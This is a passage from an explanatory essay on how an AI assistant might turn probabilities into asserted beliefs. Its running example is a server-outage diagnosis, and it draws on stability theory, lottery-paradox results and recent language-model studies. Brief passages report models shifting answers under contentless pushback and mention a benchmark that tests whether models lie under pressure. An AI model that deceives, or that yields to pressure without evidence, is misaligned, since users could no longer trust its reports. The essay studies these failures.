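Suppose the engineer points out that "the network" covers two different faults, one in a router and one in a cable, and the assistant gives each a probability of 0.135. Nothing it knows about the outage has changed. But "the database or the network" is no longer stable, because its least likely members now have a probability of 0.135, which is lower than the release's 0.25. "The database, the release or the router" comes closest to being stable, but the router would have to be more likely than the cable, and they are equally likely. The assistant therefore believes only what it is certain of.

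| Possibilities the assistant distinguishes | Strongest stable belief | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Database, anything else | Not the database | 0.52 |
| Database, network, release | Not the release | 0.75 |
| Database, release, router, cable | None short of certainty | 1 |

Dividing the possibilities more finely never adds a belief about the original question. If a set is stable on the finer list, the coarser possibilities that overlap it also form a stable set, because each is at least as probable as the part of it inside the original set, and the total probability outside does not increase. Finer distinctions can remove beliefs, however, as they did here, so an assistant that always drew every distinction it could would rarely have any beliefs to report.

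Leitgeb replies that the division into possibilities is part of the context, along with the stakes and the question at hand. This gives him an answer to the lottery paradox. When someone asks which of 1,000 tickets will win, every ticket is equally likely and the only stable set contains all of them, so she has no belief about whether any particular ticket will win. When she asks only whether ticket 1 will lose, there are two possibilities, that it loses (probability 0.999) and that it wins (0.001), and she believes that it will lose. She never holds all 1,000 such beliefs in a single context, so they don't produce a contradiction.

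The reply is reasonable for a person who considers one question at a time, but it helps less with a system whose answers end up in the same log. If three engineers each ask about a different cause, the assistant considers two possibilities each time and ends up denying all three causes. Each denial is stable relative to its own question, but together they are inconsistent. Stability guarantees consistency within one division of the possibilities, so the conditions on thresholds across contexts are still necessary between divisions.

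Goodman and Salow object to stability itself. They imagine someone who will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.99, it seems right to believe that this will take at most seven flips, which has a probability of 0.992. If the first flip lands tails, the probability of heads by the seventh flip falls to 0.984, so one should give up that belief and expect heads by the eighth. Tails on the first flip was compatible with the original belief, so a stable belief would have survived it. With s = 0.5, the theory rules out the original belief because the chance that heads first comes on the seventh flip is 1/128, the same as the chance that it comes later. After six tails, the belief would therefore have a probability of exactly 0.5, which is not above s.

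Their objection targets a version stronger than Leitgeb's, in which one threshold governs both belief and stability and stays the same after new evidence. In the outage, this version would leave the assistant with no uncertain beliefs, because the probability of "the database or the network" can fall from 0.75 to 0.52 if the database turns out to be fine. Leitgeb's version avoids this by letting the threshold change. But a designer who sets a threshold of 0.74 based on how much harm an error would do has no reason to accept 0.52 just because the database was ruled out.

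Even Leitgeb's version protects a belief only against evidence that rules out some of the listed possibilities. In Goodman and Salow's example, the deck is 90% likely to be ordinary and otherwise consists entirely of aces of spades. If the only question is which deck it is, the belief that it is ordinary is stable. But drawing an ace of spades makes the trick deck about 85% likely, which reverses the belief even though the card could have come from either deck. Most log lines also make one cause more likely without eliminating another.

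### Evidence and pressure

An assistant whose credences never moved would be useless, so we need to separate shifts that respond to evidence from those that don't. Bayes' rule gives a standard. For a claim p and a new piece of text E,

odds of p after E = odds of p before E × P(E | p) / P(E | not-p).

Text is evidence to the extent that this last ratio differs from 1. The assistant's credence of 0.75 that the release wasn't the cause corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Here is how four messages should affect it:

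| New text | Ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A log line twice as likely if the release was at fault | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| The same log line, pasted again | 1 | 0.60 |
| "Are you sure?" from someone who always asks | 1 | 0.75 |
| An objection from someone who disputes 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones | 1/3 | 0.50 |

The last two rows show that an objection's wording doesn't determine whether it is evidence. An experienced engineer's doubt can justify a large shift in confidence even if she gives no reason. If she repeats the doubt on the same grounds, it shouldn't justify a further shift.

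Testing for a weaker kind of consistency doesn't require knowing how reliable an objector is. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that, on average, a model shouldn't defer more often when its confidence in an answer is high than when it is low. Both stubborn and deferential models can meet this condition.

The standard is hard to apply to long texts. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after reading 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy, though nobody had tried to trick it. Some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to the arguments in the texts, and a count of changed stances can't separate those from the rest. A better test would give a model the same two opposing texts in both orders. Under Bayes' rule, the order doesn't affect the final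 credence, so the texts' content wouldn't justify any difference between the two results.

Credences can also drift without new information. *From Drift to Coherence* studies models that answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and finds that their probabilities change before settling. A model's own answers give it no new evidence about the world. Its credence may fluctuate a little, but it should satisfy the martingale condition, meaning that the expected next credence equals the current one. If an assistant could predict that its credence would fall from 0.75 to 0.6 after ten more answers, its credence should already be 0.6. Until the drift stops, whether a claim clears a threshold depends partly on when someone asks. The paper's methods reduced the drift without lowering accuracy.

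Testing a model's calibration is unlikely to reveal inconsistent behavior. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found no strong correlation between models' calibration and how often they behave inconsistently.

### Measuring stability in language models

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) applies Leitgeb's idea to 12 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models have 3 to 72 billion parameters and were released between February 2024 and March 2025, so they are well behind today's best. The test statements concern which countries cities are in, which conditions drugs treat, and what words mean. Some are about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and a model should suspend judgment about those.

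A probe reads a model's activations for each statement and gives probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither" that add up to 1. If "true" is the most probable, the statement counts as a belief. If "neither" is the most probable, the model counts as suspending judgment. Dies and colleagues then use the Lockean thesis to set a threshold t for each model and domain, equal to the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that count as beliefs.

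The threshold is derived from the probe's classifications of what the model believes, whereas a designer would normally choose a threshold first and use it to classify beliefs. It ranges from 0.357 to 0.557 across the 36 combinations of model and domain, and is below one half in 20 of them. It can be below one half because the probe has three options, so a statement with 0.40 for "true", 0.35 for "false" and 0.25 for "neither" counts as a belief.

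The stability of a belief P is the share of the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve which leave P above the threshold:

γ(P) = (number of statements x with P(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

A second probe estimates the conditional probability P(P | x) from the sentence "Given x, P." Pairing each of Llama 3.1 70B's 628 beliefs about cities with 1,211 other statements produced 760,508 sentences.

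| Domain | Average stability, median model | Variation in stability that the belief's own probability predicts |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 46% |
| Drug indications | 0.71 | 39% |
| Word definitions | 0.74 | 47% |

A typical model's average belief about drugs fell to or below the threshold when probed together with 29% of the other statements. A belief's probability predicted less than half of the variation in stability, so two beliefs with the same probability can differ considerably in stability. The remaining variation isn't just noise, because after adjusting for probability, Dies and colleagues found that the same beliefs tended to be unusually fragile across models, with positive correlations in 99% of model pairs. The correlations were modest, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31, and could partly reflect the shared statements and measurement method. Larger models weren't consistently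 more stable.

The researchers then tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs with almost equal probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true or false, and challenged the answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" They measured how much the probability of the model's first answer changed per challenge, in either direction.

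The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely above zero in 11 and was entirely below zero in one. A difference of two percentage points will rarely move a claim across a threshold, so the measure is better suited to ranking beliefs than to deciding which to assert. Since the challenges contained no facts, nearly all the movement they caused was a response to pressure.

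The measure counts how many statements defeat a belief, while under Leitgeb's definition a single piece of compatible news that defeats a belief makes it unstable. The measure also gives every statement equal weight, whether it is relevant or not. Dies and colleagues condition on one listed statement at a time, whereas Leitgeb considers every proposition that can be built from the possibilities, including the proposition that a whole group of them is false, so a belief with γ = 1 could still be unstable in his sense. Because their threshold can be below one half and isn't tied to a stable set, high scores don't imply that the beliefs are consistent or closed.

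Language models also differ from the believers in Leitgeb's theory in what can defeat a belief. In the theory, someone who believes that Oslo is in Norway disbelieves that it is in Sweden, because her beliefs are closed under logical implication. A language model may believe the first and suspend judgment about the second. The score then includes the probability that Oslo is in Norway given that it is in Sweden, which should be near zero. This lowers the score, although the fault is that the model hasn't ruled out Sweden.

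Most pairs of statements are unrelated. Llama 3.1 70B suspended judgment on nearly half of the statements about cities that it didn't disbelieve. Supposing that Norminsk is in Jamoates shouldn't change the probability that Surat is in India. If that probability drops anyway, either the model or the probe is sensitive to irrelevant text. It may be the probe, because a different way of estimating the conditional probabilities pushed the scores towards 1, though it ranked the beliefs similarly.

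High stability isn't always good. Dies and colleagues note that a false belief that no counterevidence could change would get an excellent score. A designer would want a system's beliefs to change little in response to irrelevant statements and correctly in response to relevant ones, which requires measuring the two separately.

### Longer conversations and the weight of evidence

A model that knows a subject well may appear consistent as a conversation grows just because it gets the right answer each time. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable. It compares the model's belief before and after the context grows, so a change can't be the correction of a wrong answer. Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code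 and mathematical text did, but models with that training also made more logical errors, so agreement on the surface doesn't guarantee consistency in the underlying belief.

Evidence-driven shifts can go wrong too, by being the wrong size. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish the content of a belief, which is the current estimate, from its weight, the amount of evidence behind it. Their example is a coin with an unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with no preference among the possible biases and sees k heads in n flips gives the next flip a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Two such observers can agree now and disagree later:

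| Flips seen so far | Credence in heads now | After 16 more flips with 4 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 6 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 47 heads in 62 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With a threshold of 0.6, both observers initially assert that the next flip will be heads. After they see the same new evidence, only the second still asserts this. Applying the threshold to their credences before that evidence does not distinguish the two observers.

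Li, Wu and colleagues measured weight by giving models old evidence, adding m new flips and seeing how far the new estimate followed each. If a is the effect of the old proportion of heads and S the effect of the new one, the weight is

w = m × a/S.

For an ideal observer this equals the number of old flips. The experiment covered nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each saw 64 flips either as a written-out record or as a summary of the counts, which are the same evidence in two forms. It then gave an estimate without first reasoning in text, in answer to one of two questions that should also have made no difference. One asked how many of the next 100 flips would be heads, and the other asked for the probability of heads on the next flip. Here are the weights for four of the models:

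| Model | Record, next 100 flips | Summary, next 100 flips | Record, next flip | Summary, next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every entry should be 64. The nine models treated the record as worth between 20 and 53 flips and the summary as worth between 9 and 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. These errors can move a credence across a threshold. If a model has a credence of 0.75 and then sees 16 more flips, a quarter of them heads, its credence should fall to about 0.65. At a weight of 9 it falls to 0.43, and at a weight of 151 it falls only to 0.70. A model with the low weight would therefore wrongly withdraw the claim at a threshold of 0.6, and a model with the high weight would wrongly keep it at a threshold of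 0.68.

Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that the models make a new estimate from the text each time instead of keeping a running count of the evidence. An experiment with steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, supports this. In two models with 8 billion parameters, a vector could install the estimate that a long record of flips would have produced, but without any text for the model to reread. Sixteen new flips then removed most of the installed difference, while a neutral passage about a library left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, the installed estimate lasted about as well as one formed from an actual record.

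Reasoning in writing before answering largely corrected the weights that Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B gave the evidence. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. The 64 flips then counted as 58 to 67, whether presented as a summary or a record, although miscounts carried over into the answers. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. These results are all for coin flips, where the right answer is exact, which is rarely the case with evidence about a server outage.

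Assistants that run for a long time often replace old text with a summary to save space. If the outage assistant replaces a log of 64 restarts with the note "restarts usually fix this", its credence may not change at first, but it loses the numbers it needs to work out how much the next failure should lower that credence. The note "48 of 64 restarts fixed this" is better, provided the assistant computes with those numbers when new results come in.

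### Requiring several answers to agree

The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a model will say something it doesn't believe when a prompt pressures it to lie. To identify a lie, the testers first need to know what the model believes, so they ask it in several ways without the pressure and credit it with a belief only when its answers agree.

A designer could use the same rule before letting a system assert anything. In the outage example, the rule works well if the questions are different enough. The engineer and the manager got conflicting answers about the database, so under the rule the assistant has no belief about it. But three rewordings of "Was it the database or not?" would all get the answer "not", and the assistant would then count as having a belief that isn't stable when it distinguishes all three causes. With few questions, answers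 also often agree by chance. A model that answered three yes-or-no questions at random would give the same answer to all of them a quarter of the time.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score a belief by how well the model's answers to related questions fit together, instead of repeating the same question. When they added distracting text to the context, answers with high scores were more likely to stay the same. They also trained models to keep the structure of their beliefs the same across contexts, which made knowledge of obscure facts about 30% less brittle.

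Consistent answers still don't show the weight of a belief. The observer who has seen six flips and the one who has seen 62 would both report a credence of 0.75 however the question was worded. To distinguish them, a tester has to give both the same new evidence and ask again.

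## Choosing the whole set of claims together

Claims can each pass their threshold and still form a bad set. High enough thresholds keep an assistant's claims consistent but don't make them deductively closed, so an obvious inference from them may lead a reader to an improbable conclusion. Two theorems show that choosing better thresholds can do little to fix this.

### Why judging claims one at a time fails

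Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, ask whether any rule for turning credences into beliefs meets four conditions:

1. *Universal domain.* The rule works for every coherent set of credences.
2. *Consistency and completeness.* The beliefs are jointly consistent and include either p or not-p for every proposition p.
3. *Propositionwise independence.* Whether the agent believes p depends only on its credence in p.
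4. *Certainty preservation.* If every credence is 0 or 1, the agent believes exactly the propositions with credence 1.

No rule meets all four requirements if the propositions include all their own negations and conjunctions, and at least two propositions that aren't each other's negations could be either true or false. Completeness is an unreasonable requirement because it forbids suspending judgment. But if deductive closure replaces it, the only possible rule is to believe whatever has a credence of 1.

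The outage example shows why. Suppose a rule treats the three causes alike and lets the assistant believe a denial, such as "the network did not cause it", at a credence of 0.9. By independence, the assistant must then believe any of the three denials at 0.9, whatever its other credences are.

| Credences in database, network, release | What the assistant must believe | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | The database, at 0.8 | It denies the other two at 0.9 |
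| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | Not the network, at 0.8 | This follows from "the database" |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | The database, at 0.6 | It denies the other two at 0.8 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | Not the network, at 0.6 | This follows from "the database" |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | All three denials | Their credences are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 |

The last row is a contradiction. The chance of error that the rule allows in a denial doubles every two rows, so a table that starts from 0.99 is longer but still ends in a contradiction.

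Giving each proposition its own threshold doesn't help. Let the thresholds be u for "not the network", v for "not the release" and x for "the database", with u and v above one half. "The database" entails "not the release", so closure requires x ≥ v. If the credences in the two denials equal their thresholds, the credence in "the database" is u + v − 1. Closure requires the assistant to believe it was the database, so x ≤ u + v − 1. Together, these inequalities give v ≤ u + v − 1, so u ≥ 1. The argument doesn't apply to Dorst's threshold for naming a winner, but only because that threshold depends on the credences in rival answers, which already violates independence.

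Dietrich and List derive their result from the theory of voting. Equally likely possibilities are like voters who each accept the claims that would be true in that possibility, so the credence in a claim is its share of the vote. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any voting method meeting a few plausible conditions makes one voter a dictator. A related theorem covers votes on logically connected claims. If the group's judgments need only be consistent and closed, there is a fixed set of voters such that the group accepts a claim exactly when everyone in the set does. A rule based only on vote shares treats all voters alike, so the set must include every voter, and a claim is accepted only if its credence is 1.

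Dietrich and List (2021) prove in *The Relation between Degrees of Belief and Binary Beliefs* that the obstacle remains even if credences don't fully determine beliefs. The obstacle comes from trying to relate each belief to a single credence.

An older theorem concerns rules that accept any claim above a threshold unless an exception applies. John Pollock proposed an exception for claims that belong to a minimally inconsistent set whose members are all above the threshold. A set is minimally inconsistent if it is inconsistent but removing any member makes it consistent. This exception excludes claims about lottery tickets, but *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (Douven and Williamson 2006) shows that it also excludes every other uncertain claim. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and an assistant has a credence of 0.95 that last night's backup completed. For each ticket in a large lottery, consider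 the claim "either the backup did not complete or this ticket will lose". Each of these claims is at least as probable as the ticket's losing, so it is above the threshold. Together with "the backup completed", they imply that every ticket will lose, which contradicts the highly probable claim that some ticket will win. The exception therefore applies to the claim about the backup.

Douven and Williamson's general result assumes that there are finitely many equally likely possibilities, that a condition stated purely in terms of logic and probability is sufficient for accepting a claim, and that conjunctions of accepted claims are also accepted. Suppose a claim that rules out possibility w meets the condition. Swapping w with another possibility v gives a claim that rules out v and has the same logical and probabilistic features, so it must also be acceptable. Repeating this for every possibility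 gives acceptable claims that together rule out every possibility.

The three causes of the outage aren't equally likely, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It would apply if the designer divided them into 100 equally likely cases, 48 of them database faults. Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, argues that a very similar proof works under much weaker assumptions. *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?* denies that the general result shows as much as has been claimed.

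Every available approach gives up one of Dietrich and List's conditions:

| Approach | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Believing only certainties | Completeness, along with every uncertain belief |
| Thresholds below 1 for each claim separately | Closure, and sometimes consistency |
| Stability theory, Lin and Kelly's rule, accepting claims in order | Propositionwise independence |
| Using a threshold only when the credences happen to give closed beliefs | Universal domain |

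Dietrich and List favour giving up independence or weakening closure. Propositions bear on one another, so belief in one can reasonably depend on credences in others.

### Accepting claims in order

Kyburg's *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) discusses a simple rule of this kind. The assistant goes through its claims one at a time and accepts each sufficiently probable claim unless it conflicts with those already accepted. With a threshold of 0.5, all three denials about the outage are probable enough, so the assistant accepts the first two it considers. It then has to reject the third and blame the remaining cause.

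| Denial considered last | Cause the assistant names | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Not the database | The database | 0.48 |
| Not the network | The network | 0.27 |
| Not the release | The release | 0.25 |

Each result is consistent and closed, but the results attribute the same evidence to different causes. In the example of the 1,000 servers with one intruder, an assistant that checked the servers alphabetically would clear the first 999 and conclude that the intruder was on the last, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

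Considering the most probable claims first gives the best of the three results for the outage, but it can't break ties. Kyburg also describes how a similar rule by Keith Lehrer handles a lottery in which each ticket has a slightly different chance of winning. The rule eliminates the least likely winner, then the next, until only the favourite remains, leaving the conclusion that the favourite will win even though its chance may be tiny.

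Under a rule by Choh Man Teng, the assistant recalculates each claim's probability given the claims it has already accepted. With a threshold of 0.7, the outage assistant accepts "not the release" at 0.75. The probability of "not the network" then falls from 0.73 to 0.48/0.75, or 0.64, which is below the threshold, so the assistant stops before it blames the database. But the risk of error builds up over many steps. With a threshold of 0.99, the assistant would clear servers until 100 remained, and the probability that all 900 cleared servers were clean would be only 0.10.

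Combining the results of every possible order doesn't work either. Accepting every claim that appears in any of the results brings back the inconsistency, and accepting only the claims that appear in all of them leaves nothing beyond the original evidence, at least in the lottery. Kyburg tolerates joint inconsistency and limits how many accepted claims an argument may combine.

A designer could instead have the assistant settle basic claims first and infer the others from them. Dietrich and List point out that this can still produce absurd results. In their example, three premises each have a credence of two thirds, but their conjunction has a credence of zero. A rule that accepts each premise at two thirds also accepts the conjunction, because it follows from the premises.

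### Comparing rival answers

Lin and Kelly's rule, which rules out any answer that is much less probable than a rival, needs no order. In the version that Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, use, an answer with probability p_i stays open if

p_i / p_max > (1 − θ)/θ,

where p_max is the highest probability of any answer and θ is a threshold of at least one half. The assistant believes that the truth is among the open answers, along with everything that follows from this. In the outage, the network is 0.56 times as probable as the database and the release 0.52 times as probable.

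| θ | Ratio an answer must exceed | Strongest belief | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | The database | 0.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | Not the release | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.43 | None about the cause | 1 |

The rule violates independence, as it must. With θ = 0.70, the assistant doesn't rule out the release, which has a probability of 0.25. If the database had a probability of 0.74 and the network 0.01, the assistant would rule out the release at the same 0.25, because the leading answer would be much more probable.

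The most probable answer always stays open, so everything the assistant believes about the outage, at any θ, would be true if the database had failed. If its credences and its list of possible causes stay the same, all the claims it makes in different contexts can therefore be true together, even when θ changes. The designer can move θ freely without losing this consistency, which thresholds for individual claims achieve only if they are set high enough.

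A reasoner has to answer every question from the same list. Suppose the assistant uses a list of three causes for the engineer, but a separate list of two answers for the manager's question, "Was it the database or not?" The denial is the more probable of the two answers, so with θ = 0.51 the assistant would tell the manager that the database didn't fail while telling the engineer that it did. If it used the list of three causes for both, it would tell them both that the database failed.

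According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lin and Kelly imagine a slow, precise system that updates probabilities and a fast one that updates plain beliefs, and they want the rule to keep the two in agreement after new evidence. This is possible because the rule uses ratios between probabilities. When evidence rules out some answers, the probabilities of the others all grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. An assistant could therefore store which answers are much less probable than which others, cross out answers as it learns more, and get the same beliefs as it would by recalculating every probability. As with stability, this doesn't cover evidence that makes one answer more likely without eliminating any.

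Lin and Kelly's rule also yields beliefs more often than Leitgeb's stability theory. Douven and Rott report how often a randomly chosen set of probabilities gives at least one uncertain belief. These are the results for a threshold of 0.9:

| Rule | Three possibilities | Four possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lockean threshold | 51% | 78% |
| Lin and Kelly | 39% | 54% |
| Stability | 18% | 16% |

Random probabilities may not resemble those that real evidence produces, but the difference also appears in ordinary cases. For the coin flipped until it lands heads, stability gives no belief about the number of flips with a probability below 1. Lin and Kelly's rule with θ = 0.9 gives the belief that it will take at most four flips, which has a probability of 0.94.

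The drawback is that the assistant can believe something improbable. With ten possible causes and θ = 0.8, it could believe with a credence of only 0.31 that the database failed, if each of the other nine causes had a probability of about 0.077. A designer could require a minimum credence for asserting the cause, but then the assistant might assert the premises of an argument and withhold its conclusion.

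### A store of claims and a solver

Engineers have approached the same problem by letting a model answer freely and then repairing its answers. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stored a model's past claims with its confidence in each, together with rules about which claims conflict. A solver then looked for a consistent way to label the claims true or false while overriding as little of the model's confidence as possible. When asking a new question, the system could also show the model relevant stored claims. In 2022 Eric Mitchell and colleagues presented ConCoRD, which used a second model to detect how pairs of answers were related, so nobody had to write the rules by hand.

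Suppose the outage assistant has stored three claims, any two of which could be true together:

| Claim | Credence | Cost of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| The backup job finished at 02:00 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| The server was off from 01:00 to 03:00 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| The backup job runs on that server | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The penalty for rejecting a claim is the natural logarithm of its odds, so it is larger for claims held with more confidence. The solver rejects the claim that the job runs on that server and keeps the other two, which are consistent with each other.

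The repaired set may still be wrong. The original credences were incoherent, because the chances of error in an inconsistent set must add up to at least 1, and here they add up to 0.6. If we treat the three claims as independent apart from the conflict, the chance that the first two are true and the third is false was 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. Ruling out the case in which all three are true, which had a chance of 0.504, raises this to 0.216/0.496, or about 0.44. The solver's choice is therefore the most probable consistent combination, but it more likely than not contains a mistake. If the server was on all night, the solver has kept a false claim and rejected a true one.

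A solver also depends on being given the relevant conflicts. If it were given only the pairs of claims that conflict, it would detect no problem with this set or with the three denials about the outage.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested a repair that adjusts credences instead of verdicts, moving them to the nearest coherent values. On a small Qwen model with no further training, this raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. The drop is consistent with Joyce's proof about coherence and accuracy, which concerns a credence's distance from the truth, not which side of one half it is on. Suppose a model gives a true claim a credence of 0.55 in one wording and 0.05 in another. Averaging gives 0.30 for both and lowers the total squared error from 1.105 to 0.98, but the model,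 which had accepted the claim in the first wording, now accepts it in neither.

### Filtering a whole answer

Conformal filtering aims for an answer with no false claims at all, with a probability the designer chooses. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024. To get answers that are free of errors at least 90% of the time, the designer could proceed as follows:

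1. Collect 99 past answers to similar questions, split each into separate claims, give every claim a confidence score, and have experts mark the false ones.
2. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim. Removing everything up to that score would have left only true claims.
3. Arrange the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff.
4. Remove every claim in a new answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

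If the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, its recorded score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 99, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th is at least 90 in 100. When that happens, only true claims remain, and true claims are always consistent.

The scores don't have to be coherent or calibrated, though poor scores make the filter remove more claims. The method also benefits when errors occur together. Ten credences of 0.99 guarantee only a 0.90 chance that all ten claims are true. But if all ten depend on reading the right log file, they may be right or wrong together, and the past answers will reflect this.

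The guarantee is an average over questions, so the risk of error may be much higher for a question about an unusual outage. It also covers only one answer at a time. If a program combines 100 filtered answers, up to ten of them will contain an error on average. Filtering can also remove most or all of an answer's content.

In a chain of reasoning, removing a weak claim can leave later steps without support. If the filter removes "the server was off at 02:00", it should also remove "so the backup could not have finished then", whatever score that step has. Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues developed a version of the filter for such chains in 2025. It maps which claims depend on which, and keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps that support it. This makes the remaining argument easier to check, but one doubtful early step can cause the filter to remove everything after it.

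### Training for coherence

Repairs after the fact don't change the model's credences. Dragonevskiy instead adds a penalty during training, equal to the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the model's credences. The bettor may use only small groups of related claims, because checking a large set of credences for full coherence is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Some bets pair a claim with its negation. Others exploit changes in the model's credence in the same claim when the question's format changes.

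Ordinary training doesn't discourage these differences between formats. Suppose half the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, but 60% of the formal text comes from those who assert it and 60% of the casual text from those who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in a casual one. At a threshold of 0.5, it would assert the claim to a user who writes formally and deny it to one who writes casually. Style is good evidence about who wrote a text, but a user's style isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. Training on more text of the same kind would not remove the difference.

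Dragonevskiy's main experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. One version trained only on answering factual questions. The other also had the betting penalty and an "anchor", which penalized credences far from the truth on claims with known answers. These are averages over ten training runs, measured on new material:

| Measure | Questions only | With penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|
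| Guaranteed profit from a claim and its negation | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Guaranteed profit from two formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 94.0% | 91.4% |

The bettor stakes half a unit on each side, so a profit of 0.041 corresponds to an average gap of about 0.08 between the credences in the two formats, down from 0.23. A gap of 0.08 can still move a claim across a threshold. For example, a claim might have a credence of 0.75 in one format and 0.67 in the other.

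The anchor alone reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but didn't reduce the profit from different formats, so the betting penalty accounts for the reduction across formats. In Phi-3.5, a model from another family, the improvement largely carried over to a wording of negation not used in training. One of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost its accuracy on facts, but four more runs with adjusted settings did not.

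These results come from one author and have not been peer reviewed. Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project if incoherence within a single format was negligible, and by the criterion set in advance, it was. The focus on differences between formats came from a later analysis of the data.

### Consistent but wrong, or consistent but silent

The main objection to all these methods is that a set of claims can easily be consistent without being right or useful. A solver can keep a false claim and reject the true ones that conflict with it, and a filter can delete nearly everything. Training produced both kinds of failure when Dragonevskiy left out the anchor. Two of the four runs collapsed. Some credences settled at 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative, and others became extreme and agreed with one another but no longer matched the truth. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost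 no measured incoherence within a format even before this training, but it was nearly certain about most statements, so its low score partly reflects overconfidence.

Dragonevskiy replies that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, and that the anchor supplies the rest. The main experiment supports this to some extent, because coherence improved greatly with no clear loss of accuracy. But the anchor needs claims whose truth is already known, and nobody knows the cause of a new outage in advance. A model anchored on capital cities may still be badly wrong about servers.

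A designer can also choose the set of claims by a standard that rewards true content and penalizes errors. The outage allows seven sets of beliefs that are consistent and closed. Suppose each true belief about a cause or its denial scores 1, each false one −2, and the assistant's credences are right:

| Strongest belief | Credence | Expected score for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| None about the cause | 1 | 0 |
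| Not the release | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Not the network | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Not the database | 0.52 | −0.44 |
| The database | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| The network | 0.27 | −1.38 |
| The release | 0.25 | −1.50 |

Believing that the database failed scores badly, even though each of the two denials that together imply this would have a positive score on its own. The assistant should assert only that the release wasn't the cause. If the penalty for an error were below about 1.5, it should name the database, and if the penalty were above 3, it should say nothing about the cause. As with Lin and Kelly's rule, the answers at different penalties are compatible, since all of them would be true if the database had failed.

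The calculation is easy with three causes, but the number of sets grows very quickly as causes are added, so practical systems rely on solvers and small groups of claims. The method also takes the credences as given. If the assistant had wrongly assigned 0.9 to the network, the method would select a consistent set of false claims. To detect such errors, the designer has to compare the assistant's reports with the causes that engineers later confirmed, and count both the false claims it made and the true ones it left out.
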